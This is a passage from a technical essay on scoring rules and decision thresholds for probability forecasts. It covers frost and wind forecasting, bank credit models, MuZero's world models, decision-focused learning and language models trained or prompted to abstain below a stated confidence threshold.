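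A user with a higher threshold would rank the two providers differently. Provider B's forecasts lead to 14 more treatments and prevent 6 more losses, so they are better only if treatment costs less than 6/14, or about 43%, of the loss. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.5, Provider A's forecasts would save a little money and Provider B's would save none.

Provider B's forecasts were also better at distinguishing snowy nights from dry ones, so the case doesn't prove that the bias itself made them valuable. Baldwin and Kain's *Examining the Sensitivity of Various Performance Measures* isolates the effect of bias with a simple geometric model. One circle represents the area where it rains and another the area where rain is forecast, with their centres a fixed distance apart. The most valuable forecast circle is larger than the real one at a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, because missing rain is expensive, and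 smaller at a ratio of 0.5.

Thornes reports that the road forecasting industry has traditionally accepted a slight bias towards frost in its yes/no forecasts, because an untreated road can lead to a lawsuit costing millions, while wasted salt costs tens of thousands. An honest probability needs no such bias, because each user can choose their own threshold for acting, and a road authority has good reason to choose a low one. If the forecaster also inflated the probability, the authority would be allowing for the same risk twice, and other users would get a number adjusted for road authorities.

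People may also stop responding to a forecaster who is biased towards warnings. Half of Provider B's snow forecasts were false alarms. Roulston and Smith model this effect by supposing that the share of warnings people obey rises with the probability threshold at which the forecaster issues them. In the simplest version the two are equal, so if the forecaster warns at 0.2, people obey only one warning in five. For users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 and evenly spread risks, the average cost is then 43.6 per 100 at stake. The best policy is to warn only at 0.6 or above, which lowers the average cost to 35.6.

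### Recent studies of AI weather models

Evaluations of AI weather models from 2025 and 2026 often report results for users with different thresholds. The results differ between users because of forecast errors, not misreports, but a user who acts on a wrong number loses money in either case.

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared an AI model called ArchesWeatherGen with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using European forecasts for 2021. An ensemble is a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting points, which provides probabilities. The two had similar accuracy for temperature by the usual measures. They then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost 15 days ahead. Using the AI model cut costs by up to 15% for hardy crops that die only in severe cold, but raised costs by up to 11% for crops sensitive to mild cold. These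 farmers have different costs, and they also need forecasts of different events because their crops are damaged at different temperatures.

In a third task, wind farms had to choose how much power to promise, and the costs under the two models hardly differed. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, so it rewards much the same accuracy as a general score does.

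Other studies measure which users benefit at all. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that a single day-ahead AI forecast helped only users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an AI ensemble helped those with ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that models' rain and wind forecasts had little or no value for users with ratios below 0.01.

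These numbers also depend on what "no forecast" means. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sent forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025. In one region, historical averages alone gave a 9% chance that the rains would start in the week after June 26. A farmer who could see that they hadn't started by then should have put the chance at 42%. Comparing a forecast with the 9% would greatly exaggerate its value. Aitken and colleagues also point out that farmers who take a forecast at face value benefit only if it is better than what they already believed, which is why the misreports in the earlier table could have negative value.

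Some value curves would not show a misreport at all. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents an AI system for predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) both try many probability thresholds for each cost-loss ratio and report the highest value. This measures what a user could gain after learning the best threshold from past results. If a model halved all its probabilities, the curve would stay the same, because a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 would then get the best results by acting at 0.1. A new user who acted at 0.2 could lose a lot of money. Murphy diagrams do show this loss, because they assume that users act when the reported probability exceeds their cost-loss ratio.

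### What a new user can undo

A user can reverse a distortion such as halving every probability. Doswell and Brooks give the extreme example of a forecaster who is always wrong, predicting rain on every dry day and sun on every wet one. An intelligent user would find this service very valuable and would do the opposite of what the forecaster advised.

Loveday and colleagues compare distortions of this kind in a simulation. An ideal forecaster reports the true probability, which is always between 0 and 0.5. A second forecaster reports half the true probability, a third reports twice it, and a fourth adds random noise to it.

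| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Can a user recover the true probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.100 | Already reported |
| Half | 0.106 | Yes, by doubling |
| Noisy | 0.108 | No |
| Double | 0.125 | Yes, by halving |

The forecaster with the worst Brier score is as useful as the ideal one to anyone who knows about the doubling, because they can undo it. The noisy forecaster scores better, but its users can't fully recover the information behind its forecasts.

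A user usually has to learn the correction from past outcomes. AutoFcst's thunderstorm probabilities were generally too high, so its users should act only when the forecast is somewhat above their threshold. By contrast, Loveday and colleagues' own illustration has a user with a 40% threshold acting at about 23%, which would suit forecasts that were too low. If the developers change what they reward and the model's reports become biased in a different way, the old correction will mislead users.

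If a model gives the same report for different beliefs, no correction can recover which belief produced it. Aitken and colleagues prove a version of this for yes/no forecasts, using a theorem the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. Someone who has only the merged report can't work out the full probability from it, but someone who has the probability can work out the report and act on that, so having the probability can't make them worse off on average.

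Relabelling can still reduce the harm from a misreport. The model from the earlier example reports 0.01 every night, though the risk is 1% on half the nights and 15% on the other half, so a user with good records reads 0.01 as 0.08. The table shows the average cost per night for two new decisions, each with a loss of 100.

| Cost of protecting | Honest reports | 0.01 at face value | 0.01 read as 0.08 |
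|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |

At a cost of 5, relabelling recovers 3 of the lost 5, because the user now protects every night. At a cost of 10, it recovers nothing, because 0.08 is below the threshold, so the user still never protects. Merging the two kinds of night is harmless only when both risks are on the same side of the new threshold, as they are for the original inspection.

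The same is true of the model that reports only 0 and 1. Its reports of 0 correspond to an average risk of 0.1, and its reports of 1 to an average of 0.6. Users who correct for this avoid the negative values in the earlier table, and the Brier skill score rises from −0.36 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 for honest reports. The user with a threshold of 0.6 gains nothing from the correction, because protecting and waiting have the same expected cost for that user when the risk is 0.6.

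The storm icon also merged forecasts in this way. A user who saw a 30% chance of thunderstorms and a high chance of rain could guess that meteorologists had raised the number and, with enough records, could learn how often such forecasts came true. But the original forecast might have been 12% or 28%, and a user with a threshold of 25% would need to know which.

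## Accuracy outside the weighted region: weather models and learned world models

In most of the examples so far, the model had a good estimate and reported something else. Many forecasting models can't do that. A formula with a few fitted coefficients has only one estimate, the one it outputs, so any wrong numbers are errors, not misreports. These errors can occur without a side reward, and they can harm a new user just as much as a misreport.

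A simple model may be unable to fit the whole range of risks, so improving it in one region makes it worse in another. A more flexible model should face less of this trade-off because it could fit every region. But if the score gives no weight to a region, training does nothing to correct even a flexible model there.

### When a model is too simple to fit everywhere

Suppose the machine's risk of failure depends on the temperature. Cool, mild and hot nights are equally common, with risks of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.55. A simple linear model's forecast has to rise by the same amount from cool to mild as from mild to hot, so it can't match all three risks.

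| | Cool | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Line with the best Brier score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A line with the best inspection score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The line with the best Brier score has errors on all three kinds of night. On mild nights it forecasts 0.25, which triggers an inspection that isn't worth its cost. The line fitted to the inspection score leads to the right decision every night. On hot nights it forecasts 0.25, which badly understates the risk but is still enough to trigger an inspection.

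The best argument for training on a tailored score is that a model that has to be wrong somewhere does less harm where its errors don't change the decision. But those errors can matter when someone reuses the forecasts for a different decision. A user with a threshold of 0.4 and a loss of 100 should protect on hot nights. The Brier line's forecast of 0.50 leads this user to protect, but the tailored line's 0.25 doesn't, which leaves the user 15 worse off on average each time.

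Vinciotti and Hand (2003), in *Scorecard construction with unbalanced class sizes*, make this argument about banks that predict which customers will default. If missing a bad customer is r times as serious as wrongly flagging a good one, the bank's threshold is 1/(1 + r). For the machine, r is 4, so the threshold is 0.2. Banks like simple, interpretable formulas such as logistic regression, which adds up a customer's weighted characteristics and converts the total into a probability.

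If a bank plotted its customers by income and debt, such a formula would have to place everyone with a 10% risk on one straight line and everyone with a 50% risk on a parallel line. If the true lines aren't parallel, ordinary fitting produces a kind of average of them, which may be inaccurate near the bank's threshold. Vinciotti and Hand therefore give more weight to customers near the threshold. Nobody knows in advance which customers those are, so the method starts from a rough estimate and improves it in stages.

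They compared this local method with ordinary logistic regression on three sets of British banking data, the largest with 21,618 personal loans, of which 11% went bad. The local method usually had lower costs, but it needed a new fit for every value of r, whereas the bank could use the ordinary fit at any threshold. They tested each local model only at the threshold it was fitted for, so they measured the benefit of tailoring but not the loss from using a model at a different threshold.

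### When the choice of score stops mattering

Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, study how the choice of score matters when data are plentiful. If some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities, every strictly proper score leads to that setting, and the choice of score affects only how precise the estimates are with limited data. If no setting does, each score generally produces a different compromise, which favours some users over others. Their example is a storm forecast for a coastal town, where fishermen stay ashore even at a fairly low probability, while restaurant owners cut their staff only at a high one.

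In one of their simulations, the true probability depends on the square root of a predictor, but the model uses the predictor itself. Their fitted coefficients give the following forecasts:

| Value of the predictor | True probability | Fitted with the log score | Fitted with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

The log score has more weight near 1, and the model fitted with it is closer to the truth there. When the true probability is 0.80, the model fitted with the Brier score is closer. A user with a threshold of 0.75 would act on the Brier model's forecast of 0.76 but not on the log model's 0.70. For some thresholds above 0.6, the two models led to different actions in about 17.5% of cases. Both scores are strictly proper, so a model can fit poorly in a region even when its score gives that region weight.

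The choice of score doesn't always matter when the model is wrong. In another simulation, the errors were symmetrical, and six different scores all produced nearly the same model. Elliott and colleagues consider the required symmetry unlikely in practice.

The compromise should shrink as the model becomes more flexible. If the machine model could choose a separate number for each kind of night, it could report 0.05, 0.15 and 0.55 and get the best possible result under both the Brier score and the inspection score. Vinciotti and Hand accept that the threshold needn't affect how a bank estimates probabilities if the model is flexible enough to include the true ones.

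But the flexible model would get the same inspection score if it reported 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, or 0, 0.19 and 1. It can report the accurate probabilities, but training could also settle on others. Elliott and colleagues' mathematics has the same limit. With a score that is proper but not strictly proper, enough data lead to a model with the best achievable expected score, but its probabilities may still be wrong.

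### Scores for a whole distribution

The most detailed evidence comes from wind forecasts, which need a different kind of score because wind speed can take many values. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the wind speed will be x or lower, and let y be the speed that actually occurs. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual speed is x or lower and 0 otherwise. At any one speed x, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the wind be no stronger than x?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all speeds.

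The threshold-weighted CRPS adds them up only above a chosen speed:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx, taken over speeds above the cutoff.

The cutoff is a wind speed, not a probability like a user's decision threshold. This version of the weight divides a score among events, whereas the weight w(t) from earlier sections divides it among users who care about the same event.

Suppose the cutoff is 15 metres per second (m/s), and two forecasts agree that there is a 10% chance of a 20 m/s wind. One forecast puts the remaining 90% on a wind of 5 m/s and the other puts it on 14 m/s. If the wind turns out to be 5 m/s, the penalties are:

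| Forecast | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 5 m/s, 10% chance of 20 m/s | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 90% chance of 14 m/s, 10% chance of 20 m/s | 9.06 | 0.05 |

The two forecasts in the table would receive equal threshold-weighted penalties at any other wind speed too. *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the score stays the same if all the probability below the cutoff moves to the cutoff itself. The score therefore depends on the total probability below the cutoff but not on how that probability is spread. The free region contains every forecast that agrees with the honest one above 15 m/s. Someone whose drone can't fly in winds above 10 m/s would draw opposite conclusions from the two forecasts.

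### Weighting by outcome and the forecaster's dilemma

A more obvious way to emphasize extreme events is to give extra weight to the days when they happen. Unlike the threshold-weighted CRPS, this makes the score improper. Suppose the operator multiplies the model's Brier penalty by 4 whenever the machine fails. A model with a belief of 0.15 then expects a penalty of

4 × 0.15(1 − q)² + 0.85q²

for reporting q. This is lowest at q = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.85), or about 0.41, so the score rewards the model for exaggerating. If only the failures counted, the best report would always be 1.

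*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how public debate creates this incentive. People often examine forecasts only after a disaster, especially one that forecasters missed, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster will look good. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. If managers review the sales forecast only on such days, it will seem too low even if it is well calibrated, because demand on those days is unusually high.

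Some banks do something similar by duplicating the records of bad customers in their training data. Vinciotti and Hand show that adjusting the class sizes by the right factor is equivalent to moving the threshold. With a factor of 4, a true risk of 0.2 becomes 0.5, so the bank can act on anything above 0.5. But a true risk of 0.15 becomes 0.41, which would mislead anyone who took it for a real probability. A user who knows the factor can convert it back.

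Wessel and colleagues tested outcome weighting on British wind forecasts. They multiplied each day's CRPS by a weight that rose with the observed wind speed and reached its maximum at the 90th percentile. On days with winds above that level, the resulting model had a 26% better CRPS than a model trained in the usual way. But over all days, its Brier score for predicting whether the wind would exceed that level was 18% worse, because it forecast strong winds much too often.

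This failure is worse than a poor fit outside the weighted region, since it affects the events that the developers wanted to predict. Even perfecting the model wouldn't fix it, because the outcome-weighted score rewards exaggerated probabilities over the true ones. The threshold-weighted CRPS never rewards a model for departing from the true probabilities, though it may not penalize the departure either.

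### Training on strong winds

In their main experiment, Wessel and colleagues trained models on the threshold-weighted CRPS itself. The models forecast wind speeds 48 hours ahead at 124 British weather stations. The Met Office's global system runs 18 simulations, and a short formula converts their average and spread, along with the time of year, into the centre and width of a bell curve. Since wind speed can't be negative, the formula cuts the curve off at zero. They fitted the formula to data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested it on the following 15 months.

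They set the cutoff at each station's 80th or 90th percentile of wind speed. Compared with training on the ordinary CRPS, training on the threshold-weighted version improved that same score on new data by an average of about 0.8% at the 80th percentile and 1.3% at the 90th. The ordinary CRPS got worse, and it got worse by more where the gains for strong winds were larger. The table shows the losses at the 90th percentile for two kinds of bell curve:

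| Curve | Loss in overall CRPS, threshold-weighted training | Loss in overall CRPS, mixed score |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 3.64% | 1.58% |
| Truncated logistic | 2.85% | 1.75% |

The mixed score is the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted CRPS. With the truncated normal curve, it kept nearly all of the improvement for strong winds while more than halving the overall loss. Averaging the forecasts of an ordinary model and a threshold-weighted one also worked well, and it lets users change the balance without retraining.

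The 1.3% gain and the 3.64% loss are percentages of different scores, so they don't show that the training did more harm than good. The gains depended on having a lot of data. Training on a single station's records brought little benefit for strong winds, and a higher cutoff required more stations. Few users would therefore gain much from this kind of training unless strong winds matter far more to them than ordinary ones.

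The loss of accuracy in this experiment comes mostly from using one bell curve for both strong and light winds. The curve has only a centre and a width, so the settings that best match strong winds also determine the forecast for light winds. The light-wind forecast can't vary independently, even though the score doesn't constrain it.

Wessel and colleagues used simulated data to test a model that could fit both the body and the tail of a distribution. They generated 1,000 values from a formula with one parameter for the location of the body and another for the heaviness of the upper tail, then tried to recover both parameters using the same formula. The threshold-weighted CRPS, with a cutoff at the 90th percentile, identified the tail parameter fairly well but hardly constrained the body. The ordinary CRPS did the reverse. Since the formula was correct in both cases, the poor estimates came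 from the scores putting too little weight on those regions, not from the formula being unable to fit them.

### Do more flexible models avoid the trade-off?

A second paper, *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025), compares three increasingly flexible kinds of model at the same stations: the short formula, a neural network that sets the centre and width of a bell curve, and a neural network that generates 250 possible wind speeds without assuming any particular curve. The forecasts are for 72 hours ahead, and about 2.5% of the observed wind speeds exceed the cutoff of 12.5 m/s.

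They decided against training on the threshold-weighted CRPS alone because it does not score the forecast below the cutoff, so several models could tie for the best score. Instead, they tried adding three different terms to the ordinary CRPS: the threshold-weighted CRPS, a penalty for poor overall calibration, and a penalty for poor tail calibration, meaning that winds above the cutoff were more or less frequent, or more or less severe, than the model forecast. The table shows the percentage changes from ordinary CRPS training for the two terms that target strong winds. Positive numbers are improvements.

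| Added term and measure | Short formula | Network with a bell curve | Network with any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS: overall CRPS | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS: overall calibration | −14 | +10 | +1 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS: tail calibration | +45 | +49 | +49 |
| Tail penalty: overall CRPS | −4.8 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Tail penalty: overall calibration | −187 | −16 | −42 |
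| Tail penalty: tail calibration | +65 | +2 | +57 |

(The −187% looks alarming, but the formula's overall calibration was good to begin with. In absolute terms, the 65% improvement in the tail was larger.)

These results partly support the idea that flexibility reduces the trade-off. Both networks lost much less than the short formula when the tail penalty was added, and adding the threshold-weighted CRPS did not harm their overall calibration. But the most flexible model lost more than the bell-curve network under the tail penalty, and the bell-curve network lost little partly because its tail hardly improved. The small loss in overall CRPS from adding the threshold-weighted score did not shrink with flexibility. Both networks were also trained on the CRPS before the extra term was added, which may have limited how much they changed.

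A separate result in the same paper is more informative about regions with little weight. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues trained each network 100 times on the ordinary CRPS, with the runs differing only through randomness in training. All 100 bell-curve networks had similar CRPS values and good overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonably good to very poor. A developer who chose among them by CRPS would have left the quality of the strong-wind forecasts largely to chance.

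The CRPS is strictly proper and puts weight on strong winds, so they aren't a free region in the exact sense. The CRPS is closer to what Merkle and Steyvers call a practically non-strict score, under which very different forecasts can have almost equal penalties. Adding either the threshold-weighted CRPS or the tail penalty made the tails of the 100 networks' forecasts much more alike. All 100 networks without an assumed curve had poorly calibrated tails after ordinary training, so flexibility alone didn't help.

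### World models that only need to predict value

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Some agents also learn a model of their surroundings, called a world model, which predicts what will follow from each action. The agent can then compare plans without trying them. Predicting everything would be wasteful, since much of what an agent sees is unrelated to its rewards.

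Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define a world model that only has to be right about value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a given situation is the reward it can expect from then on:

v = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct value for each of them in every situation. It can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect those values.

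Suppose a repair is equally likely to leave a machine broken or running at full speed, and the agent's reward is the machine's output. If nothing the agent does later depends on the result, a model that always predicts half speed gives the correct value, but it is useless for estimating the risk of a breakdown. Oesterheld and Conitzer's adviser could also report a wrong distribution with the right average, but this model never learned the right distribution.

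The set of policies plays a role similar to the set of thresholds in a scoring rule. Adding policies to the set rules out more wrong models. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model with correct values for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same situation) is enough to find the best policy. If the set leaves out even one of these policies, the guarantee can fail, because the missing policy might be the only best one and the model might give it too low a value. Grimm and colleagues also construct an example with three situations, where a model gives correct values for every deterministic policy but wrong values for some policies that choose actions at random.

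### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, is the best-known system of this kind. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set records on Atari video games. Its world model learns to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices, but not what the next screen or board will look like. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss also reduces an upper limit on its errors about value.

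*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how well such a model works for policies other than the one that produced its training data. The researchers trained 80 agents on three small tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each learned model predicted with the rewards the same actions earned in the task itself.

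The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were very accurate a step or two ahead, but the errors grew with the number of steps. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the pole and spacecraft tasks. This seriously limits planning, because a model that undervalues a better policy won't help the agent find it.

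To see how much this mattered, He and colleagues had the agents plan with the learned model in two ways. A free search considered all actions equally, while a guided search favoured those suggested by the agent's policy prior, a network that has learned which actions the agent usually chooses. Both searches estimated later rewards by playing out random actions in the model, so MuZero's separate value network couldn't compensate for the model's mistakes.

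| Task | Agents | Training steps | Free search with the learned model | Guided search compared with the policy prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 30 | 100,000 | Partly worked, far below a search with the true rules | Better, given enough search |
| Spacecraft landing | 30 | 1,000,000 | Failed | Better, given enough search |
| Breakout | 20 | 500,000 | Failed | No better |

The policy prior limits the harm by keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues confirmed this in the pole task, where the guided search followed the prior more closely than the free search did and the model made smaller errors on the paths the guided search explored. MuZero can therefore play well with a generally unreliable model, as long as the agent stays close to what it already does. Someone who took the model out of the agent and used it to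 evaluate a very different plan would lose this protection.

It is less clear that the value-based training loss caused the problem, because the agents also had little experience of the actions they rarely took. A model trained to predict every detail of the screen might do badly on those actions too, but He et al. didn't train one for comparison. They suspect that richer training targets would generalize better when data are scarce, but leave this for later work. Their results do show that training a model for value equivalence doesn't guarantee that the model will be value equivalent, even for the agent's own policy.

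### Decision-focused learning and changed constraints

Companies often feed a model's predictions into a planning program, for example to choose delivery routes or schedule repairs. Developers can train the model to predict costs accurately, or train it on the quality of the resulting plans. The second approach is called decision-focused learning. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field and compares eleven methods on seven problems. The usual training target is regret, which here means the true cost of the plan made with predicted costs minus the true cost of the best plan.

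*PolyStepOR* (2026) notes that a large prediction error may leave the plan unchanged, as in the machine example, while a small error near the boundary between two plans may lead to a much worse one. A planning program's constraints, such as a budget or a fixed number of working hours, also affect which errors matter.

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, work out exactly which errors training on regret ignores. Their result covers smooth planning problems in which small changes in the predictions don't change which constraints are binding. In these problems, the training signal from regret is the ordinary prediction error, filtered to keep only the parts that would move the plan in a direction the constraints allow.

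Suppose a technician must divide eight hours between two machines. Each hour is worth 3 on the first machine and 1 on the second, and the strain of working h hours on a machine subtracts h²/2 from the total value. The best split is five hours on the first and three on the second. A model that overstates both hourly values by 10, as 13 and 11, leads to the same split, because only the difference between them matters when the total hours are fixed. Training on prediction error would correct this error, but training on regret never will, because the regret is already zero.

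Now suppose the technician is allowed to stop early. The best plan is to spend three hours on one machine and one on the other, for a total value of 5. With the model's inflated numbers, the planning program still uses all eight hours, and the total value is only 1. The model hasn't changed and its error involves no dishonesty, but the error was harmless when the technician had to work all eight hours, and now it lowers the total value by 4.

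Lee and colleagues tested their method with constraints that changed after training, and they report that it still outperformed the competing methods. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out failures like the technician's. A method can outperform its competitors and still do much worse than the best plan, and errors that were harmless under the original constraints may stay harmless after a modest change. For linear problems, their method also has an optional step that puts back some of the error it filtered out, so training would also penalize errors that don't yet affect the plan.

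Another response to changing conditions is to keep training the model. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), the decision maker chooses a plan, learns the true costs, and updates the model before the next round. This helps a user who can observe the costs and retrain in time, but not someone who must use a finished model for a new kind of decision straight away.

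## Language models trained to answer or abstain at a set confidence level

A user with a new decision may not need to retrain a language model, because they can state the new threshold in the prompt. Researchers have studied this mainly with factual and mathematical questions, where the model either answers or says that it doesn't know. The relevant probability is then the chance that the model's own answer is correct.

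Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating a threshold t with each question and telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a mistake earns −t/(1 − t). (These are rewards, so higher is better.)

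If the model believes its answer has a probability p of being correct, answering has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive when the model's confidence p is above the threshold t and negative when p is below it. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%.

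In a later version of the proposal, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 1 for a correct answer, partial credit of t for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original rewards, so the incentives are the same.

The model's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and a model that is 99% sure both answer. Someone who needs 90% confidence can't tell them apart and has to ask again with t = 0.9. Training only at t = 0.75 doesn't reward the model for getting that second decision right.

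*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the term "behavioral calibration" for correctly choosing whether to answer or abstain at every threshold. An evaluator can test for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds, without seeing the model's beliefs. If the beliefs stay fixed, a higher threshold should never turn an abstention into an answer.

### Stating a threshold in the prompt

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this with 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a mistake, which correspond to confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, though the models got 6% to 36% of the answers wrong. With a penalty of 100, an error rate of 6% means an average score of about −5, while a model that always abstained would score zero.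 The models responded somewhat more on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) on 500 trivia questions. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

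Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. However, Moon also tested four models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points. Many individual decisions were also inconsistent. For about 40% of its questions in the original format, one version of OLMo 3 abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. Fixed beliefs can't explain that pattern, although the stated threshold might have changed what the model believed.

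Larger and newer models seem to do better. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions, and told the models the confidence thresholds. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still made so many mistakes that always abstaining would have scored higher.

A model can also be too cautious. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions without the option to abstain, and estimated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then repeated the questions with stated thresholds from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more when the threshold was higher and when its earlier confidence was lower, so it was using both. But the threshold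 at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.8 × confidence − 98,

with both in percentage points. If GPT-4o had followed the instruction, that threshold would have equalled its confidence. Instead, when it was 80% confident, it was indifferent at a stated threshold of about 46%. At a stated threshold of 50%, it needed about 82% confidence before it was more likely to answer than to abstain.

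The switch was also gradual. From the point of indifference, a 31-point rise in the threshold raised GPT-4o's chance of abstaining only from 50% to 73%. Other models had different biases. An extra point of confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold for GPT-4o, 1.5 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3. Only DeepSeek was close to the one-for-one trade the instruction required.

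### A separate model for each penalty

If prompts don't work well, developers can train the model on the reward itself. Mohamadi and colleagues did this by training a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for each penalty. They trained the copies on 3,994 competition mathematics problems and tested them on another 2,538. The last three columns of the table show what each model would score with a penalty of 0, 1 or 10 points per wrong answer, calculated from its rates of correct and wrong answers.

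| Penalty in training | Equivalent threshold | Abstained | Wrong | Points per 100 questions, penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.5 | 77.0 | −25.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 8.2% | 6.1% | 85.8 | 79.7 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 13.0% | 5.2% | 81.8 | 76.6 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 34.4% | 2.8% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

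At each of these three penalties, the model trained for that penalty scored best. Using a model at a different penalty could lower the score substantially. The model trained with free mistakes would score −25.9 at a penalty of 10, so a user would be better off without it. Where mistakes were free, the model trained for a penalty of 10 scored about 26 points less than the model trained with free mistakes. Matching the model to the penalty mattered less when the penalties were close. At penalties of 2 and 5, the model trained for a penalty of 1 scored slightly higher than the models trained for those penalties.

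The results were starker for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles. The version trained with no penalty for mistakes averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when scored without a penalty, but −2.36 when scored with a penalty of 20. The version trained with a penalty of 10 still scored 0.56 at a penalty of 20. The version trained directly on a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

Mohamadi and colleagues calculated these cross-penalty scores from each model's existing answers, without telling the model the new penalty and asking it to answer again. The scores therefore measure how well a model trained at one penalty does under another when it isn't told of the change. They don't show whether it could have adapted if told.

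### One model trained on several thresholds

One model might learn to follow whichever threshold the user gives if the threshold is varied during training and stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on the same mathematics problems, choosing each penalty at random from the five in the table. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. This suggests that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training and that the model settled on a compromise.

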